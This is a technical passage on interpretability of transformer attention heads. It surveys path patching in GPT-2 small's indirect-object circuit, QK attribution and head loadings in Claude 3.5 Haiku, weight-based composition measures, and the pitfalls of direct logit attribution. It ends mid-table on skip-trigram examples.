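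For each earlier head in turn, Wang and colleagues used path patching to replace only the signal it sends into the name movers' queries, taking the replacement from a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped significantly when they did this for heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These are the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), which give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51.

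The S-inhibition heads' outputs contain two signals. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, and the position signal identifies where that name first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentences but replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For instance, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. The table gives the resulting logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one.

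| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", although neither the sentence nor the name movers' weights have changed. The six results fit the sum $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 or −1 for the position signal and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the token signal, with an average error of 7% of the original difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. These experiments replaced the heads' whole outputs, not just the path into the queries, so some of the effect may have reached the logits by other routes.

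The position signal can be as simple as a multiple of one vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of a single direction in which it writes, discarding everything the head had read from the sentence. Scaling the vector one way made name mover 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, whatever the names were.

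### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Path patching shows that a connection matters, but it doesn't show what the vector passing through it represents. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used a method called QK attribution to find out. It works with features, which are directions in the residual stream that stand for some property of the text, such as "this is a first name". To find them, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

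$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + r_i$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, $d_a$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $r_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. Substituting this into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } r$$

Each term pairs a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position, and sorting the terms by size shows which pairs account for the score. The number $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ measures how strongly the head responds to a pair and is fixed after training, while the feature strengths $f$ depend on the text and on how earlier layers have processed it.

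Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The circuit resembles the one in the two-layer model but matches meanings as well as tokens. The heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" respond mostly to a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key. Later heads attend to "Sally" partly because it carries a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate.

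Several pairs of features can independently raise the same attention score. When the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" and then "Aunt Mary", part of the score comes from "Mary" matching "token after Mary", and part comes from the aunt-or-uncle feature matching itself. The mixed pairs contribute little. Describing the head as one that attends to "the token after Mary" would therefore leave out part of what determines where it attends.

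*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs this kind of analysis on any head, and one of its examples shows how little an OV matrix may reveal. A head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Its query has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key has one for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head does induction on rhymes. But it reads a line break and promotes a line break, exactly as a literal induction head would. An analyst with only the OV matrix would find an ordinary copying head and miss the role of rhyme.

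#### Multiple-choice answers

Kamath and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B". Their earlier method, which held attention patterns fixed, could show that the answer came from the "B" token, but not why the model had attended to that token instead of "A" or "C".

QK attribution revealed a "correct answer" feature on the key side. It interacts with a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question", and with the constant part of the query. These heads therefore attend to correct answers to some degree in any context, and more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is due. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens, and in two further versions also added it to the tokens of A or C. The effect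 on the model's answer supported this mechanism.

Earlier layers determine that 1945 is correct, and the heads only use the result. The researchers traced the feature back to others representing 1945 and the end of the war, but could trace it no further because the autoencoders' errors obscured what came from other tokens.

#### Concordance and discordance heads

In another prompt, the model is asked whether the color of a banana is yellow. It says yes, and it says no if "yellow" is replaced by "red". Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads compare the words directly, attending from the color to "banana". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the banana's color. Concordance heads attend when the two words fit together, and discordance heads attend when they don't. For yellow and banana, the features raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance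 heads' scores. For red and banana, these effects are reversed.

The outputs of these heads then lead to features for a plausible property or for a false statement, and those features lead to "Yes" or "No". In the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

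The same heads respond to arithmetic. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "no" when asked whether 18+6=23. At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. This feature raises the concordance heads' scores when paired with "5" and the discordance heads' scores when paired with "6". Here too, there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

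These heads are a fairly good case for treating a head as a unit, at least on the few prompts examined. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, so the weights alone suggest that the former detect matches and the latter detect mismatches. The weights don't show what is being compared, such as fruits and colors or numbers in a sequence, because that depends on the features earlier layers supply.

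### What the softmax leaves unexplained

QK attribution explains a single score, but a head's attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 3 and 0, which puts 95% of its attention on the first. If the second position's score rises to 6, the first position's share falls to 5%, even though the feature pairs behind its score haven't changed. A feature pair that adds the same amount to every position's score has no effect on attention, however large that amount is.

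Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. To explain why a head attended to "1945", someone still has to check by hand the positions it passed over. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. They don't know how common such rules are, because their work has so far looked at one pair of positions at a time.

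### Same-set suppression

*HeadVis* describes a head whose own weights explain only part of its behavior. This head, in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, and it tends to connect names that don't belong together. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attends to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

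Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, though one is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's query and key weights produce this result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After these weights transform them, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives low scores to cities that belong to the country, which leaves the odd one out with the highest score. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

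On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". No property of the word "a" explains that. In QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote exactly those Zambia features, so the vector at "a" contained information about Zambia by the time the same-set head acted.

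Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10, as same-set suppression predicts. With 51 other African countries the attention was usually higher, but the median was only 0.27, so something specific to Ivory Coast must also have contributed. The evidence for the earlier head's role is its attention and its output, and ablating it would be a stronger test. Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what the same-set head does, since some of its examples don't involve places.

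### Finding composition in the weights

The experiments so far all required running the model on chosen text. It would be much quicker to find out from the weights alone which heads feed which. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this purpose. For K-composition it is

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}$$

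where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the earlier head writes mainly in directions that the later head's keys read. For Q-composition, one transposes $W_{QK}$, and for V-composition, one uses the later head's OV matrix instead.

In the two-layer model, the score identified the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads. Corrected scores show that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original scores seemed to show almost no composition beyond the link to the previous-token head, partly because of a software bug.

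The score works much less well in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads with known connections did not reliably score higher than random pairs. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that this is partly because the score gives most weight to the directions with the largest singular values, whether or not the heads use those directions to communicate.

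Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores size. It takes the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head writes to and the 64-dimensional subspace that the later head's queries, keys or values read from, and measures the overlap:

$$PK = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_m$$

The angles $\theta_m$ come from pairing the directions of the two subspaces as closely as possible. The result is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

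Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by projection kernel and by composition score, then checked whether the top pairs contained heads with a known role, such as name movers or induction heads. On a summary measure where a perfect ranking gets 1, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since 36 of the 144 heads had a known role, a random ranking should get about 0.25, so the composition score was hardly better than chance. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). The test is lenient because it gives credit for finding heads with known roles even if the two heads in a pair have no real connection.

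Some of the connections it found are real. The top 20 for queries include the path from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6, and the top 20 for keys include paths from previous-token heads to induction heads. But the connections from duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' keys don't appear even in the top 30. The kernel also makes head 4.7 central, though this head attends almost entirely to its own position. Its weights overlap with those of many other heads, but the residual stream already carries information forward at each position, so it is unclear what the head adds.

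A simple calculation suggests why overlap between whole subspaces is a blunt measure. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected kernel of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. If they also share one direction exactly, the kernel rises by a little less than 1. Yet one direction is enough to carry the signal that reduces a name mover's attention to a particular name. Trained heads differ from random ones in many other ways, which can easily obscure a difference this small.

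Merullo and colleagues therefore split each OV matrix into its 64 singular directions and scored them separately, which made the connections between heads stand out. For example, one direction of S-inhibition head 8.6 has a composition score with name mover 9.9 that is five standard deviations above the average. To check whether such directions matter, they deleted them from the weights one at a time and measured how much more the name mover attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring direction of an S-inhibition head generally reduced this by 7–14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

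The method failed on the textbook case of K-composition, between previous-token and induction heads, probably because of the amount of information involved. A signal that means "avoid the first name" fits in one dimension, but an induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary, so the signal it reads may well be spread over many directions.

### Which directions a head uses on a given text

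Weights show which directions a head can respond to. Whether it does so depends on the text, and a second group of methods takes this into account. Splitting the QK matrix into singular directions turns a score into a sum of 64 terms:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, calculated these terms for GPT-2 small on 256 IOI sentences. When a head attended strongly to a token, 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score, and often only two or three did. The number of directions a head uses fits its function. Previous-token head 4.11 uses mainly one, whereas duplicate token head 3.0, which has to compare whole tokens, uses a broad set. When a head is not attending strongly, its score depends on a completely different set of directions.

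They then asked which earlier heads had written in the active directions. With all 64 directions included, many heads seemed to contribute to the name movers' queries, and the known connections didn't stand out. With only the active directions included, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out. Repeating this step backward from the name movers gave a map of the circuit from ordinary runs of the model, without any patching. After filtering for the most frequent connections, the map included 69% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had named. These made up 52% of the heads on the map, though the others aren't necessarily mistakes. The map also traces what makes "Mary" a suitable target, which Wang and colleagues had left aside, and shows that the model adds this information very early.

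In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined why so few directions are enough. In a small artificial model where they could see the features directly, training turned the head's singular directions toward the features it had to respond to, and they proved that this must happen under certain conditions. Real models don't allow such a direct check, but in Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough to account for how much higher a token scored than its competitors. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions.

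They also found that the directions contributing most often had some of the smallest singular values. This is a serious problem for the composition score, which gives those directions the least weight.

Measuring contributions on real text can mislead too. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed each type of head in the IOI circuit. S-inhibition heads appeared in every trace that started from a name mover, and previous-token heads appeared in 98% of traces that started from an induction head. When the ranking includes the first layer, two duplicate token heads in that layer move to the top in almost every case. But these heads write at every position and rank just as high on sentences where no name repeats, so their high rank isn't evidence that they play a role in this task.

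*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the softmax problem. Its method removes one signal at a time (one direction written by one component) and recalculates the attention over all positions, until the head no longer attends to the token. A signal counts only if it raises that token's score relative to the scores of other tokens. For IOI in Google's Gemma-2 2B, this reduced the average traced circuit from 7,086 connections to 215. The method identifies the signals that make a head attend where it does, but it doesn't show what each signal means. An automated test found a description that fit better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

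The traces also differ from one sentence to another. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depends heavily on which of the two names comes first, and heads receive systematically different signals in the two cases. In Pythia-160M, the circuit depends more on small changes in wording. On the same task in four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals directing their attention were often specific to one language.

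## What later layers do with a head's output

A head's output is a vector added to the residual stream, and it affects the prediction only through the weights that multiply it afterward. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, matter because the name movers' query weights act on their output. An analyst who looked only at their direct effect on the logits would conclude they do almost nothing.

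The simplest case mathematically is V-composition, where the output enters another head's values.

### Virtual heads

Take an earlier head with attention pattern $A^1$ and OV matrix $W^1$, and a later head with pattern $A^2$ and OV matrix $W^2$. Let $x_j$ be the residual vector at position $j$ before the earlier head acts. Leaving out all other components, the later head receives

$$x'_j = x_j + \sum_{k \le j} A^1_{jk}\, W^1 x_k$$

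and writes

$$h^2_i = \sum_{j} A^2_{ij}\, W^2 x_j \;+\; \sum_{k} \Big( \sum_{j} A^2_{ij} A^1_{jk} \Big)\, W^2 W^1\, x_k$$

The first sum is what the later head would write, with the same attention pattern, if the earlier head had added nothing. The second sum has the same form as the equation for a single head, with $A^2 A^1$ as the attention pattern (the bracket is one of its entries) and $W^2 W^1$ as the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. Its attention weights still sum to one at each position, and its OV matrix still has rank at most 64, because a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors.

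In the IOI circuit, for example, a duplicate token head moves information from the first "John" to the second, and an S-inhibition head moves it on to the final "to". If the duplicate token head attends from the second "John" to the first with a weight of 0.8, and the S-inhibition head attends from "to" to the second "John" with a weight of 0.5, the virtual head they form attends from "to" to the first "John" with a weight of at least 0.4, even if the S-inhibition head never attends there itself.

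Elhage and colleagues suggest that models might rely on such pairs because an ordinary head is larger than some tasks require. Passing on whether the text is in the past or present tense, for example, needs far fewer than 64 dimensions. Pairs of heads supply many extra attention patterns without extra weights. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may do this instead. However, a virtual head has no weights of its own, so training can't adjust it without also changing the two heads that form it.

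### How the number of paths grows

In a model without MLPs, a signal either goes through one head at each attention layer or skips the layer via the residual stream. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, there are $(1+H)^L$ paths from the embedding to the logits, and $\binom{L}{n} H^n$ of them go through exactly $n$ heads. The table gives these counts for 12 heads per layer.

| Heads on the path | Two layers | Twelve layers |
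|---|---|---|
| None (direct path) | 1 | 1 |
| One | 24 | 144 |
| Two | 144 | 9,504 |
| Three | 0 | 380,160 |
| Any number | 169 | about 23 trillion |

Most of these paths presumably contribute very little, but there are so many that it is hard to rule out a meaningful combined effect. Looking for the largest products of weights isn't enough either. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, gives an example from a one-layer model that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". On the direct path from "IN", the largest weight favors "utions", but the correct next token is "E". A strong connection can therefore favor a wrong token, and other paths then have to outweigh its effect.

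### Removing paths of each length

Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads matter in a two-layer model without MLPs. A virtual head isn't a separate component that one can switch off, so they ran the model several times and controlled what the heads added to the stream:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path remains.
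3. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in run 2. The heads computed those from the embeddings alone, so this run contains the direct path and each head acting individually. Save the outputs that the heads compute now, which include what second-layer heads read from first-layer heads.
4. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in run 3. In a two-layer model, this restores every path.

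The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 measures the contribution of individual heads, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 measures that of virtual heads. Even combined, the virtual heads had a fairly small effect. Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path, which can only capture how likely one token is to follow another, and on the individual heads, especially those in the second layer. The software bug that affected their original composition scores did not affect this experiment.

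The experiment takes its attention patterns from the intact model, so the result can't show that heads mostly act alone. In "teal lamp and teal", for example, the induction head still attends to "lamp" in run 3, using a pattern that depended on the previous-token head in run 1. The experiment then attributes the whole gain from predicting "lamp" to the induction head alone, though the prediction depends on both heads.

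Elhage and colleagues say that the result concerns only V-composition, not Q- or K-composition, and that variants of the procedure could isolate those. The result also depends on the order of the runs. Because loss is not a linear function of the logits, the procedure credits the virtual heads, which come last, only with improvements beyond those the individual heads have already made.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows that a head's influence on a later layer's attention patterns can differ sharply from its influence on that layer's values. The researchers ablated the first-layer heads of a small two-layer model one at a time, in two ways. When they preserved the second layer's values, so that an ablation could act only through the attention patterns, heads 1, 2 and 5 were important. When they preserved the patterns instead, ablating those three heads improved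 performance. Their outputs help the second layer find the right position, but apparently interfere with the information it copies from there. Head 6 mattered most for the values. A single importance score for head 2 would average its helpful effect through the patterns with its harmful effect through the values.

Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, and there is some evidence for this. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small depends on V-composition. In Vicuna-33B, a much larger model, *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that induction heads and another class of heads V-compose to form critical paths, so the researchers intervened on both classes together. The joint intervention shows that the heads matter for the task, but it can't separate the effect of the chain from each head's individual contribution.

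According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), ablating heads with attention patterns frozen is a principled way to measure their contributions in attention-only models, because the logits are then almost a linear sum of the heads' terms. The contributions don't separate this way in an ordinary model with MLPs, because an MLP's response to one head's output depends on whatever else is in the residual stream.

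### Reading outputs through the unembedding

Most studies skip the paths and look only at a head's direct effect. Let $a$ be the head's output, $x$ the rest of the residual vector at that point, and $R$ everything that later components add. Ignoring layer normalization,

$$\text{logits} = W_U x + W_U a + W_U R(x + a)$$

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits in essentially this way. The term $W_U a$ is the head's direct effect, and the change the head causes in the last term is its indirect effect. Direct logit attribution (DLA) calculates only $W_U a$. It is popular because it gives a number for every head from one ordinary run of the model, without ablation.

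DLA misses heads that work through later components, such as S-inhibition and previous-token heads. It can also overstate a head's importance. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and a later head reads that output and writes 90% of it back with the opposite sign. DLA gives the early head +2 and the later head −1.8. The sum of 0.2 is correct, but the individual scores do little to explain how the model chose "Mary", because the two heads nearly cancel out.

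A model would plausibly do this because its layers have far more information to pass on than the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers already contain 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions. They suggest that some components free up space by deleting information that later layers no longer need. As tentative evidence, they point to heads that attend mainly to their own position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, meaning that they write roughly the negative of what they read.

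### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with MLPs, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later residual vector $r$, using the projection ratio

$$PR(r, b) = \frac{r \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

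A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left of it in that direction.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of head 0.2 (head 2 in the first layer) had a ratio of about 1 through the first two layers. The ratio fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2's output. They removed 90.7% of it in the median case, and the middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%.

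Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to head 0.2 by subtracting its output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values, leaving everything else in place. The ratio after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this connection, which is a case of V-composition whose function is to cancel the earlier head's output.

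An attention head can erase another head's output at the current position only by attending to that position or to others with a similar output. This may be easy with head 0.2, which seems to write much the same thing whatever the text is. Erasure can also make ablation experiments misleading. If someone removes head 0.2's output, the six heads that erase it have less to cancel, and the change in their output can look like compensation.

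Janiak and colleagues then measured how this affects DLA. On 30 samples, they took the model's two most likely next tokens at each position and calculated how much head 0.2 contributed to the difference between their logits. They compared this with the contribution of the six erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that depended on head 0.2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70 and a best-fit line with a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the effect that DLA attributed to head 0.2.

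They also built four prompts to produce misleading attributions. They found tokens whose unembedding directions match head 0.2's usual output, such as "bottom" and "Church", and wrote sentences in which those tokens are the correct next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07, and DLA attributes part of that preference to head 0.2. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its attributed effect stayed about the same, so the head favors "bottom" over "top" even when the text has nothing to do with a cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of four other heads that DLA had ranked highly.

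This last test shows that the head ignores the prompt, which is a separate problem from erasure. A head that always favored "bottom" would get the same attribution on every text even if no later head cancelled its output, and it would then have a real effect on the logits. The evidence for cancellation is the projection ratios and the negative correlation. The example is deliberately adversarial and concerns one head in one small model, so it shows that DLA can go badly wrong but not how often. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because a constant bias tends to average out across them. They also recommend checking DLA against activation patching, which replaces a component's activations and captures indirect effects as well.

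### Cancellation in other models

More recent work suggests that large opposing contributions are normal. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applied the same kind of attribution to 18 models at a finer scale, counting single MLP neurons and single dimensions of a head's output instead of whole heads. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution toward it, and 20 times as large in the main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small.

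The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends on how one counts. A single prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when measured against the total of all contributions, ignoring their signs, but only on dozens when measured against the net total. The second count is smaller partly because a few large positive contributions can easily add up to 90% of a small net total. An ablation experiment gives better support for the smaller count. In the main model, Oskin kept eight components at the position making the prediction and zeroed all the others there, and the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components instead did not reproduce the token on any of 115 predictions. The experiment left the other positions intact, so the eight components could still use everything the model had computed at those positions.

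Oskin interprets most of the opposing contributions as upkeep of the residual stream, because about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of what it receives. Some of the opposition may still improve the model's predictions, as copy suppression by head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. A negative attribution alone can't show whether a component is suppressing a wrong answer or clearing away an earlier output.

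Attributions also seem less reliable for early layers. When Oskin added a vector to the stream before the second layer of the main model, only about 10% of its direction survived to the unembedding, compared with up to 80% for vectors added in the last third of the model. DLA doesn't account for this loss, because it multiplies a first-layer head's output directly by the unembedding.

The unembedding may be the wrong way to interpret the output of a head in the middle of the model. Oskin compared what components write with what later components respond to. When he scored the writer through the unembedding and the reader through its own layer's representation of tokens, the correlation was −0.02. When he scored both in the reader's representation, the correlation was 0.28, which is still modest, and the real connections beat random ones of similar size in 76% of cases. A study that used only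 the unembedding would have missed these connections.

### Head loadings and the checkpointing problem

Another approach measures a head's output by its effect on features in later layers. An attribution graph diagrams a single run of a model, with features as nodes and edges that show how strongly one feature influences another. Anthropic's earlier graphs froze the attention patterns and used transcoders, networks trained to stand in for the MLPs. An edge between two features could span many layers, and its strength was a sum over every chain of heads connecting the two features.

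Kamath and colleagues wanted to know which heads carried each edge between two features, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Even in a model with 12 heads per layer, an edge across three attention layers sums over $13^3$, or 2,197, paths, because each path can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip the layer. Listing every path quickly becomes impractical, and a head that appears on thousands of them has no single contribution to read off.

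Their solution is to place features at intermediate points, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. They call this checkpointing, and they tried three ways of doing it:

- Replace the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features each travel through a combination of heads.
- Train sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer.
- Train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, and connect features only between adjacent layers.

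They chose the last option. In the other two, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until unexplained error terms dominated the graph.

With this choice, an edge between features in adjacent layers has one part that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP and one that stays in the stream. Suppose feature $s$ is active at position $j$ with strength $f_s(j)$, and feature $t$ is active at position $i$ in the next layer with strength $f_t(i)$. If $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their directions, head $h$ contributes

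$$\ell_h = f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\; \big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s\big)\; A^h_{ij}$$

The head loading is large only if the earlier and later features are both active, the head attends to the earlier one, and its OV matrix turns that feature into something resembling the later one. The head's own weights fix only one of these factors, the OV matrix.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence meaning "The opposite of 'small' is". Their earlier graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it couldn't show what turned one into the other. With the loadings, they traced these edges to a limited set of heads, whose queries contained features for the idea of an opposite. When they suppressed those query features, the model became much less likely to answer "large" and began to produce French words close in meaning to "small".

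In a transcoder graph, the connections between features are linear, even where an MLP is involved. Checkpointing with autoencoders on the residual stream loses this linearity because the real MLPs remain between the checkpoints. Kamath and colleagues therefore have to approximate the MLPs' effect with gradients, which describe only small changes around one particular input. As a result, an edge through an MLP may be hard to interpret, or hold only for that prompt.

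The cut also makes a virtual head, which is a chain of two heads, appear as two separate edges with a feature in between. This works well if the autoencoder has a feature for the information that passes between the heads. If it doesn't, the information goes into the error term and the trace stops there, although the model's computation continues. Because an edge covers only one layer, a large head loading doesn't show that the head affected the answer. An analyst still has to follow the later edges to the logits.

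Like the path-removal experiment, head loadings treat the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues explain the patterns separately with QK attribution, but changing one head can change where later heads attend. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others.

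## Small models whose heads work only in combination

Heads also depend on the other heads in their own layer. Everything later in the model receives only the sum of their outputs. As long as that sum is right, training can divide the work between the heads in ways that make little sense when each head is studied alone.

It is hard to show that a language model's heads work only in combination, because nobody knows exactly which functions the model should contain. Researchers have therefore trained small models on artificial tasks whose correct solution they can write down in advance.

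### Two heads with the same attention pattern

In the simplest case, two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern $A$ but different OV matrices, $W^1$ and $W^2$. Their combined output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W^1 x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} W^2 x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W^1 + W^2)\, x_j$$

The two heads are equivalent to one head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs. In GPT-2 small, a single head's OV matrix has rank at most 64, but the sum can have rank up to 128.

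Many different pairs of matrices have the same sum. Suppose a layer has to raise a name's logit by 2 whenever it attends to that name, the only names are Mary and John, and each head has a single dimension. Here are two ways to divide the work:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

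In the first version, one head copies Mary and the other copies John. In the second, one head raises both names whenever it attends to either, and the other raises the attended name and lowers the other name. An analyst would describe these heads very differently, but the two layers behave identically. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, penalizes both versions equally because their weights have the same total size.

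Full-sized heads have far more freedom. One can multiply the two heads' stacked value weights by any invertible 128-by-128 matrix, and their output weights by its inverse, without changing the sum. Such a matrix has 16,384 degrees of freedom. Half of them only mix dimensions within each head, which leaves both OV matrices unchanged. The other 8,192 change what an analyst would find in each head without changing the layer's output.

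Two heads rarely have exactly the same pattern, and the more their patterns differ, the less of this freedom remains. But different patterns also let a pair of heads act like a single head whose attention weights can be negative, which one head can't do alone. This happens when the second head's OV matrix is the negative of the first's, which makes their combined output $\sum_j (A^1_{ij} - A^2_{ij})\, W^1 x_j$.

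*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes one-layer models that predict the next value from examples of a linear relationship. Training divides their heads into positive and negative ones, according to the sign of one learned number. In a model with four heads, head 2 was the positive head, heads 1 and 3 together acted as the negative head, and head 4 contributed nothing to the output. Examining head 1 alone would have revealed only part of the negative head.

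### A conditional made of two heads

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if token A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Researchers at Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on sets of these rules that all start with the same token, such as "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5". When a head attends to 0, it writes the same thing whatever the current token is, so one head can't get both rules right, as with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent.

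Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can solve the task perfectly. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes the answer that would be right if 0 had appeared. If 0 is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output. The table gives an example with invented logits.

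| Text | First head writes | Second head attends to | Second head writes | Total |
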